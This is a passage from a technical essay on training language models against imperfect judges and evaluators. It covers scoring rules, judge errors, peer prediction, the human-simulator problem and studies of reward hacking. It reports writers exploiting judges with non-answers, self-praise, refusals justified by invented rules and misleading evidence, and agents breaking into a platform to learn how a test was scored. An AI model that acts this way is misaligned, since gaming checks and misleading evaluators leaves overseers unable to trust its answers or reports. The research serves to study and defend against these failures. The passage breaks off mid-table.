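The formula is equivalent to v = e0 + (1 − e1 − e0)p, which is 0.05 + 0.65p in this example. The best report therefore never exceeds 0.70, even when the writer is certain the claim is true. Anyone who knew both error rates could recover the belief of 0.8 from the reported 0.57, but a doctor who reads "57%" has no reason to make that correction.

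The judge's errors can also change which claim the writer makes. The forecasting system that scores a short phrase and its probability normally rewards naming the answer most likely to be correct, but if the judge can make mistakes, it rewards naming the answer the judge is most likely to accept. For example, a writer might give bacterial pneumonia a probability of 0.6 and viral pneumonia 0.4, but expect the judge to accept them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.55. That writer maximizes their expected score by answering "viral pneumonia, 55%".

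In the limiting case, the evaluator scores the report by its own probability for the claim, m, instead of giving a verdict. The quadratic score is then

1 − m(1 − m) − (m − r)².

This is the formula for an honest forecaster's expected score, with the evaluator's belief, m, in place of the writer's. The best report is therefore m, whatever the writer believes about the claim. If the writer doesn't know m, the best report is its expected value of m, because the expected score for any given report is linear in m.

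This can still reward honesty if the evaluator has all the writer's evidence and more, and both started from the same probabilities. The writer's estimate of m then equals p, because a writer who expected a better-informed evaluator to reach a higher probability should already have raised its own. The argument fails when the writer knows something the evaluator doesn't. For example, a writer who has seen an X-ray may give pneumonia a probability of 0.9, but if it expects an evaluator without the X-ray to say 0.4, it maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.4.

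Without a reference answer, judges tend to be lenient. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge answers from weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, every judge accepted too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points. To correct this, the researchers had the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. A model's skill at answering then predicted its skill at judging much better. But this method brings the system closer to the limiting case, because the writer then does best by guessing the judge's answer.

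### Judges that overrule the reference

A reference answer should prevent this by fixing what counts as correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that they have reason to think is wrong. The researchers replaced the reference answers to questions from four datasets with false ones. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

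Each of 13 judges then graded two answers to every question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. The instructions defined correctness by the reference, so each judge should have accepted exactly one of the two. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts answer matching false reference | Accepts true answer contradicting it |
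|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer. It seems to have rejected the false answers because they conflicted with its stored knowledge, and the true ones because they contradicted the reference. If "true" means matching the reference, e1 is 0.86 and e0 is 0.145. These add up to about 1, so v is about 0.14 at every belief, and the verdict carries no information about whether the answer matches. For Qwen-2.5-72B the two rates add up to 1.30, so on these questions a writer should lower its report as it becomes surer that its answer matches the reference, from 0.77 at a belief of 0 to 0.47 at a belief of 1.

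A further test supports the explanation that judges relied on their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. Losses were also small for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

The researchers' conclusion that larger models are no less vulnerable holds only for the models without built-in reasoning. Among those, the loss on SciQ grew from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57.6 for Qwen-2.5-72B. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost only 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size also helped among the reasoning models, since the 4B version lost 40.0. The researchers call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges, which is hard to justify because GPT-5 had nearly overcome it in 2025, losing only 2.3 points.

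Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is a poor substitute, and it increased GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers examined 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had found reasons to override the reference. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

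Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are less optimistic about newer models. They told six models to answer questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when it agreed with them, the largest gap of the six. They suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased judges. However, the experiment tested question answering. Comparing an answer with a reference is a different task, and GPT-5 did well at it.

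The paper's only test of judging used GPT-4o on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, the difference would amount to about three answers. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil and sandpaper, and the reference answer was "Yes". Because the advice was dangerous, GPT-4o marked an answer that repeated it as incorrect. This broke the grading instructions, but few people would want a system that rewards such advice.

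Artificial swaps show which source a judge follows when the reference conflicts with its knowledge, but not how often such conflicts arise in practice. Many random swaps were also absurd. Every judge did better on SciQ with plausible swaps, which are more like real mistakes, and GPT-4o's accuracy with those was 77.1%. Most importantly, the experiment counts following the reference as correct. If a real reference is wrong, a judge that follows it gives full marks to a false answer and rejects the true one.

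### When the reference is wrong

Wrong reference answers are common enough to matter, even when experts write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. The problems have numerical answers, partly because a model judge would have added errors. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the first count was lower because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts checked, they found subtle mistakes in their own work, and every corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

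*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. Every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions had originally been marked wrong. The reviewers attributed this to a wrong reference answer or a flawed question in 86 cases, to the grader in 4 and to the model in 8. On another benchmark, a rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

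This audit covered only questions the model appeared to fail, so it could find correct answers that the system had rejected but not wrong answers that the system had accepted. It therefore provides evidence about e1 but almost none about e0.

The more accurate the writer, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really mistakes in the reference. Suppose references are right 90% of the time, a writer is right 98% of the time, and they err independently and never give the same wrong answer. The system rejects 11.8% of the writer's answers, and 83% of those rejected answers are correct. If the writer is right only 60% of the time, 13% of its rejected answers are correct.

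A writer that can't predict which references are wrong scores best by lowering its stated confidence according to the formula for v. If it can predict an error, such as a factor of two that a physicist probably dropped, it scores best by repeating the error.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the system knows e1 and e0, it can adjust the score so that honesty is best again. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with any strictly proper rule S and replace it with these scores:

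accepted: [(1 − e0)S(r, 1) − e1S(r, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

rejected: [(1 − e1)S(r, 0) − e0S(r, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

To check the correction, take a true claim. The evaluator accepts it with probability 1 − e1 and rejects it with probability e1. When we weight the two scores by these probabilities, the terms in S(r, 0) cancel, because one is −e1(1 − e1) and the other is +e1(1 − e1). The terms in S(r, 1) add up to

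(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0 = 1 − e1 − e0,

which the denominator cancels, leaving S(r, 1). For a false claim the same steps leave S(r, 0). On average, the writer receives the score that a perfect judge would have given.

In the first example, a report of 0.8 now scores 1.24 if the evaluator accepts the claim and 0.31 if the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator accepts the claim with probability 0.57, so the expected score is 0.84, the same as with a perfect judge. Reporting 0.57 instead lowers the expected score to 0.79.

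The correction makes individual scores noisier, because it divides the difference between the two possible scores by 1 − e1 − e0. Here the difference grows by about half. If e1 and e0 added up to 0.95, it would be twenty times as large, and at exactly 1 no correction is possible. The system also needs accurate error rates. If it assumes rates f1 and f0, the best report is

(v − f0) / (1 − f1 − f0),

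or the nearest value between 0 and 1. In the example, assuming an e1 of 0.2 instead of 0.3 makes 0.69 the best report, and assuming 0.4 makes it 0.95.

The proof also requires that the error rates depend only on whether the claim is true, but the writer's wording often changes them. In the EMBER experiment, for example, GPT-4o accepted fewer answers when they contained a hedge. Even so, a writer with a belief of 0.7 did slightly better with an honest hedge than with a flat assertion (0.73 to 0.70).

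If the correction uses error rates averaged over hedged and unhedged answers, e1 is 0.168 and e0 is 0.1465. The hedge then has an expected score of 0.75 and the flat assertion 0.81. The correction makes exaggeration the better choice because it magnifies every difference in acceptance rates, including the one the hedge caused. Separate error rates for the two styles would solve this problem, but the writer may find other wording during training that gets false claims accepted. The requirement is easier to meet if the judge decides whether the man has pneumonia without seeing the reply.

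A similar problem arises when the writer can tell which true claims the evaluator will reject. If the evaluator rejects 30% of true claims overall, such a writer faces an error rate near 1 on those 30% and near 0 on the rest. Correcting for the average rate doesn't remove the writer's incentive to predict the verdict.

Measuring error rates normally requires a sample of questions with known answers. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from several people's judgements of the same items instead. The system records how often one person answers "yes", how often two people both do, and how often all three do. These three frequencies determine the share of true claims and the average error rates, if the system is also given whether true or false claims are more common. Without that information, it can't distinguish accurate reporters from reporters who always give the opposite of what they observed.

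The calculation assumes that different people's errors are independent once the truth of a claim is fixed. Model judges with similar training may well violate this assumption. Three copies of a judge that always agree would produce the same frequencies as three perfect judges, so the system would estimate their error rates as zero. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests models on 82 unsolved research problems, similarly warns that evaluators may share errors and that their agreement doesn't reveal how often they are wrong.

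### Scoring against another writer's answer

Peer prediction scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's, so no one has to judge which reports are true. In the original method, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, each reviewer reports an impression such as "good" or "bad". The system converts that report into a probability that a second reviewer will report "good", then uses the log score to compare that probability with the second reviewer's actual report. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to text.

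Suppose half of all submitted papers are sound and each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer with a good impression should expect the other to share it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the system converts "good" into 0.68 and "bad" into 0.32. If the second reviewer is honest, the first expects a score of −0.63 from reporting a good impression truthfully and −0.90 from misreporting it.

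Honesty is thus an equilibrium, but so is both reviewers always writing "good". Each then scores ln 0.68, or −0.39, which is better than the −0.63 from honest reports, and neither has to read the paper. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one. Under some later methods, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but at least one dishonest equilibrium scores the same.

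The original method also assumes a common prior, which means that the system must use the correct relationship between reviewers' impressions and the reviewers must agree with it. Suppose a reviewer thinks that only 10% of papers are sound. After a good impression, this reviewer puts the chance that the other will report "good" at 0.38. That is closer to 0.32 than to 0.68, so the reviewer's best report is "bad", and the method penalizes the reviewer for holding an unusual belief about papers in general.

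Two established ways to avoid assuming the prior are to learn the relationship between reports from many similar tasks and to ask people to predict each other's answers. Neither works well for free text, which has too many possible answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues use a language model instead. They put the first review in the prompt and measure the probability the model gives the text of the second. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability. On average, an informative first review scores higher than an empty one by the amount of information it shares with the second review (their mutual information).

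Two reviews can also resemble each other because of their style or because both summarise the paper. The researchers therefore have a model rewrite the reviews in a standard form. In a second version, they also put the paper's abstract in the prompt, so that repeating it in a review adds little to the prediction. They prove that effort and honesty form an approximate equilibrium if the language model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities and all the reviewers know this. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

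One test of the method used reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference and replaced one human review with a review from GPT-4. The average score fell by 2.9 without the abstract and by 5.4 with it. Both results are statistically clear over 500 trials, but the differences varied widely, with standard deviations of 20.5 and 14.7. The differences were roughly normally distributed, so the human review would score higher in only about 56% of individual comparisons without the abstract and 64% with it. The test also assumed that human reviews are better, which was reasonable for GPT-4 but may not hold for current models. It did not include deliberate attempts to manipulate the score.

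Even if the language model predicts perfectly, a reviewer is rewarded for saying what helps to predict another reviewer's review. Pointing out an error in a proof adds little to the score if almost nobody else would notice it, however serious the error is. Similarly, if two models diagnosing the man with the cough have learned the same mistaken rule about blood clots, each one's mistake helps to predict the other's, and both score well.

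### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a more general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. The developers train a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people can judge the answer.

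Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the system knows about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe.

If the training verdicts contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 2% of true claims and 2% of false ones, the translator always reports the truth, and the simulator always predicts the verdict correctly. Under the quadratic score, the translator averages 0.98 and the simulator 1. Correcting for known error rates raises these averages to 1.00 and 1.02, but the simulator still scores higher because it also predicts the mistaken verdicts.

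One reply is to improve the evaluator, for example by giving people AI assistance in examining the evidence. This reduces mistaken verdicts, which is valuable in itself. But a simulator can learn to predict the assisted evaluator instead, and will still mislead people wherever the assistance is inadequate.

Another reply is that training may favor the translator because it is simpler. The system already represents where the diamond is, so reporting this might take less computation than modelling a person's beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalties on complexity and computing time for this reason, but found possible cases where the penalties would fail. The system's internal concepts might be so unlike ours that translating them is harder than simulating a person. Training on human writing also gives language models plenty of practice at predicting what people would say.

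Developers could also check whether a reporter's answers to related questions are consistent. This would catch a careless simulator, but a person fooled by the picture also has consistent beliefs, such as that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has entered, and that the alarm is working.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Their argument shows that good scores can't establish that a reporter is honest, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce a simulator. A model might learn to answer easy questions truthfully and keep doing so on hard ones. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

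For some claims, the system can wait for better evidence, such as a laboratory culture for the man with the cough. Predicting the outcome then means predicting the culture's result, which is far harder to sway with words. Zhang and colleagues found that random checks can keep a writer truthful, so the system need not test every claim. Waiting works only for claims that a later test could settle, and in the difficult cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, every available test could be fooled.

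## What a writer learns when trained against an evaluator

The incentive arguments so far assume that the writer can predict how the evaluator will respond, but during training it doesn't have to. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever earned them the score, so a writer can learn to exploit an evaluator's mistake without knowing about the mistake or intending to deceive anyone. It only has to produce, perhaps by accident, an answer that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly.

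Many experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models. The writer answers the same question several times, and the evaluator scores each answer, often with 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected". The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It adjusts the writer to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

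In GRPO, if the evaluator accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each has an advantage of about 0.7. If all eight get the same score, the writer learns nothing from the group. The advantage doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect evaluators and observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including wrong answers.

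### Random errors and errors a writer can trigger

If an evaluator rejects true answers at rate e1 and accepts false ones at rate e0, whatever their wording, the average score advantage of true answers over false ones shrinks from 1 to 1 − e1 − e0. As long as that advantage is positive, training still pushes the writer towards true answers, though usually more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned mathematics while the evaluator gave reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were wrong, which the formula doesn't predict.

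Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make the most optimistic case for noisy evaluators. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Without noise, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

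Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% outweigh them, and the writer still learns in the right direction on average. Reversing individual answers did more damage in these experiments, because it scrambled the comparisons within each group.

The paper's title claims more than these experiments can show. The researchers chose new groups to reverse each time the writer returned to a question, so there was no consistent mistake for the writer to learn. They acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the program tests with a model that predicted the test results. The writer's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter evaluator and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller evaluator, real performance then declined while the evaluator's scores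 kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but this decline looks much more like exploitation than random noise.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built persistent errors into an answer checker. They trained two models on long sums, with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the model learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly. It stopped improving early because nearly every answer got full marks. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began writing imitation code and inventing its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the programming language's name, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

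Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well answers containing the rewarded habit do on the real task. Rewarding a common habit wastes the rest of training if the habit accompanies good answers, and teaches the writer to give bad answers if it accompanies those. A rare habit that accompanies bad answers tends to disappear before the writer can exploit it, so the checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the outcome.

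Persistent errors were much less damaging when the checker rejected true answers. When it rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

### Predicting which mistake a writer will exploit

A writer trained against an evaluator does not necessarily exploit its most serious flaw first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw the writer would exploit first. They define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the writer produces it at the start of training, multiplied by the evaluator's false-positive rate for it.

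Suppose the writer produces 256 answers at each training step. If 2% of them follow one pattern and the evaluator accepts that pattern 61% of the time, the evaluator rewards it about 3.1 times per step. If 1% follow another pattern and the evaluator accepts that one 90% of the time, the evaluator rewards it about 2.3 times per step. The evaluator is more vulnerable to the second pattern, but the first gets more reinforcement and should spread sooner.

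Lyu and colleagues tested this with one small writer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges compared its answers with reference answers, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker, hidden from the writer, recorded which answers were correct. The researchers looked for 14 known kinds of non-answer, including stray punctuation, random characters, bare claims to be correct and text written as instructions to the judge.

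On its own, the writer produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce them in the time available. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the writer on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with non-answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the writer so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how well it fooled the judges.

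The 36 main runs included three without seeding. A run counted as exploited once the share of answers that followed one pattern, were wrong and were still accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The last column of the table covers only the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Measured before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
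|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Rate of production alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The false-positive rate therefore helps identify which patterns a writer might exploit, but is much worse at predicting which one the writer will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the writer exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest rate of production. Exposure also predicted the timing, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

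Replacing a quarter of the training examples is a large change, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure, while the other had either a higher false-positive rate or a higher rate of production. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six tests. In two of them, which closely resembled the illustration above, the winning pattern was the one the judge accepted less often, 61% of the time compared with 90%. The writer initially produced that pattern in about 2.1% of its answers and the other in 0.4% to 0.6%.

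Exposure doesn't predict what happens after that. Once most answers in each group use the same exploit, the group's average score approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate later replaced the one that had won first. A judge's worst flaw may therefore matter most in a long training run, if the writer still occasionally produces the pattern that exploits it.

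Blocking a single flaw gave little protection. The researchers repeated four of the main runs with a rule that automatically rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the writer exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the writer had originally exploited, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the pattern predicted by exposure 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the writer's answers in general, so the pattern had little advantage.

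### Hard questions and accurate judges

Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original writer solved 16.6% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved 76.1% of the time. The writer exploited the judge only on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, it did so on the hard set in seven pairs and on neither set in five.

This happens because training compares each answer with the others in its group. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, so a pattern they accepted 61% of the time did no better than an ordinary attempt. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23% of answers, so the same pattern did better than an ordinary attempt, and each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, which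 may explain part of the difference.

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be more exploitable. Fine-tuning one judge in the study raised its accuracy on the writer's answers from 0.933 to 0.979. On hard problems, the writer exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns 63% and 61% of the time, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Ordinary answers seldom contain these patterns, so the accuracy test couldn't reveal the weakness.

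Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had already found that model judges are more accurate than rule-based checkers on fixed sets of mathematical answers but more vulnerable to exploitation during training. They recommend discriminative judges, which classify an answer directly instead of writing out an assessment. xVerify, a discriminative judge in the study by Lyu and colleagues, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the writer never exploited it. It has only 0.5 billion parameters, so a judge doesn't need to be large to resist these patterns.

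Some recent general-purpose models also resist these patterns well. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the most successful pattern against it on only 1.5% of problems, and the researchers didn't train a writer against it because the expected number of rewards was so low. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected almost everything, but it accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems, which was enough to make it potentially exploitable.

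Because the study used seeding, it can predict which pattern a writer will exploit first if the writer already produces it, but not how often such habits arise by themselves. None of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation. The experiments also lasted only 300 steps and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, unlike linguistic calibration training.

However, exploitation also occurs without seeding. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that even GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers trained a writer against a vulnerable judge, 94.3% of its answers shrank to an opening phrase with no solution. In another experiment they describe, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

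A more capable writer may find flaws in the evaluator that nobody has listed, or deliberately look for them. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, mainly to learn how their test was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats.

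### Rubric judges that fill in the gaps

A rubric judge scores many criteria separately, so a writer can gain from the judge's small mistakes without changing its whole answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter writer against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured how much of this new credit went to criteria that a separate panel of three models unanimously judged unmet.

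With the weak judge, the wrongly credited share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The panel could share some of the judges' mistakes, but on an independent medical benchmark, the writer trained against the weak judge also got worse late in training, while the one trained against the strong judge kept improving.

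The wrong credits fell into three kinds of similar size: the answer met only part of a criterion, the judge credited content that the answer only implied or left out, or the judge accepted a related topic or concept in place of the required claim. In 16.6% of the cases, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. These cases matter most for honesty. If a criterion requires the doctor's note to call pneumonia probable but unconfirmed, a judge that overlooks the missing "unconfirmed" gives full credit to a note that states pneumonia as fact.

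Even training against the strong judge didn't ensure better answers. After medical training, the panel preferred the trained writer's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original writer's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained writer gave longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a rubric judge so they would know when exploitation began. The judge gave a bonus for one feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, a 4-billion-parameter writer learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478.

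Writers tended to pick up features sooner when those features often accompanied good answers, which fits production being an important part of exposure. They took longest to pick up self-praise in both tasks, but it did the most damage. The writer trained on health questions scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before any training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

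### Stronger judges and human evaluators

A writer can learn to fool a stronger judge by training against a weaker one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the rubric experiment, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained writers against those judges. When the smaller judges scored immediately, the writers' rewards kept rising, but the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them eventually fell.

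Writers trained against the smaller judges that reasoned before scoring also received high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the writers had learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and then declare the refusals appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter writer used this approach to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons in a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence of quality if the same false justification raises both judges' scores.

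Human evaluators had similar problems in earlier experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained writers with rewards designed to imitate human judgement, then asked people to check their answers. The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Training made the answers more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the passage questions. On programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

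The trained writers defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. People with more time might have caught more of these errors. The evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but that result is hard to interpret because the payment scheme encouraged them to claim certainty. For judging a program, an evaluator received $9 for a fully confident correct verdict, $1 for a fully confident wrong one, and $2 for reporting 50% confidence. An evaluator who was purely guessing could expect $5 from claiming certainty and $2 from reporting 50%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the reported confidence as true probabilities.

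### From wrong answers to misstated beliefs

These experiments show that training can increase the number of wrong or poor answers that an evaluator accepts. They did not test whether the evaluator's errors distort a writer's reports of its beliefs when the writer is trained under a proper scoring rule. The claim that such errors would distort those reports is an inference from the theory and related results.

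The closest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who had a checker accept slightly wrong answers to sums, first on either side of the correct value and then only above or only below it. The one-sided checker accepted a smaller range of wrong answers but led to worse performance, especially in one of the two models. They suggest that it pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating the result. An evaluator that interprets hedges as expressing too little confidence might similarly push a writer towards overstating its confidence, but this experiment used answers to sums rather than statements of belief.

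Random errors also do more harm when the writer has to state a probability. Even if they hardly affect which answer it gives, they can teach it to misstate its confidence, because a proper scoring rule rewards it for predicting the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the best report for a claim the writer thinks is 90% likely to be true is 74%.

A writer could learn to exploit an error in the judge by giving a non-answer with high stated confidence. Under the rule for a short answer with a probability, the best expected score is the square of the chance that the judge accepts the answer. If the writer knows only its average success rate, honest attempts at the hard mathematics problems, which succeed 16.6% of the time, would score about 0.03 on average. A non-answer that the judge accepts 61% of the time would score 0.37 if the writer stated 61% confidence.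 On the easy problems, honest attempts would score 0.58, so the writer would have no reason to switch.

Misread hedges may turn up more easily in training than the patterns in these experiments. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the writer produced a known pattern only about once in 9,200 answers before seeding, whereas "certain" and "likely" are ordinary words. If an evaluator reads one of them too favourably, the writer will probably use it often enough for training to reinforce it. But the gain from each use may be small, and none of these studies measured how quickly a writer would learn to exploit such a word.

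GRPO can reward exaggeration even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose a writer gets 80% of a certain kind of diagnosis right. For each patient, it writes eight answers with the same diagnosis, four giving a probability of 80% and four giving 100%. The evaluator reads both numbers correctly and scores them with the quadratic score.

| Stated probability | Score if the diagnosis is true | Score if it is false | Average score | Average advantage under GRPO |
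|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | −0.56 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.56 |

Training favours the exaggerated answer even though the honest one has the higher average score. All eight answers in a group concern the same patient, so the diagnosis is either true for all of them or false for all of them. Exaggerating by claiming 100% instead of the honest 80% scores 0.04 more when the diagnosis is true and 0.36 less when it is false. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes this gain and loss equal in size, so the exaggerated answer gets an advantage of +0.94 when the diagnosis is true and −0.94 when it is false. Since the diagnosis is true in 80% of groups, its average advantage is positive.

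If the training program subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, the exaggerated answer has an average advantage of −0.02, and training again favors the honest answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division.

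## Testing and repairing an evaluator

An evaluator can agree with people about ordinary answers and still reward bad ones once a writer trains against it, so testing it takes more than measuring agreement. The checks below follow the order in which an evaluator works, because an early fault can hide a later one. For example, if a claim isn't on the evaluator's list, rewording it never changes the score, so a test using that claim can't show how the evaluator reads hedges.

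### Six checks in order

| Check | What the tester does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of claims | Adds, removes or reverses a claim that matters to the audience | The score stays the same |
| Readings | Asks the evaluator and members of the audience what probability the same answers express | The readings differ for some phrases |
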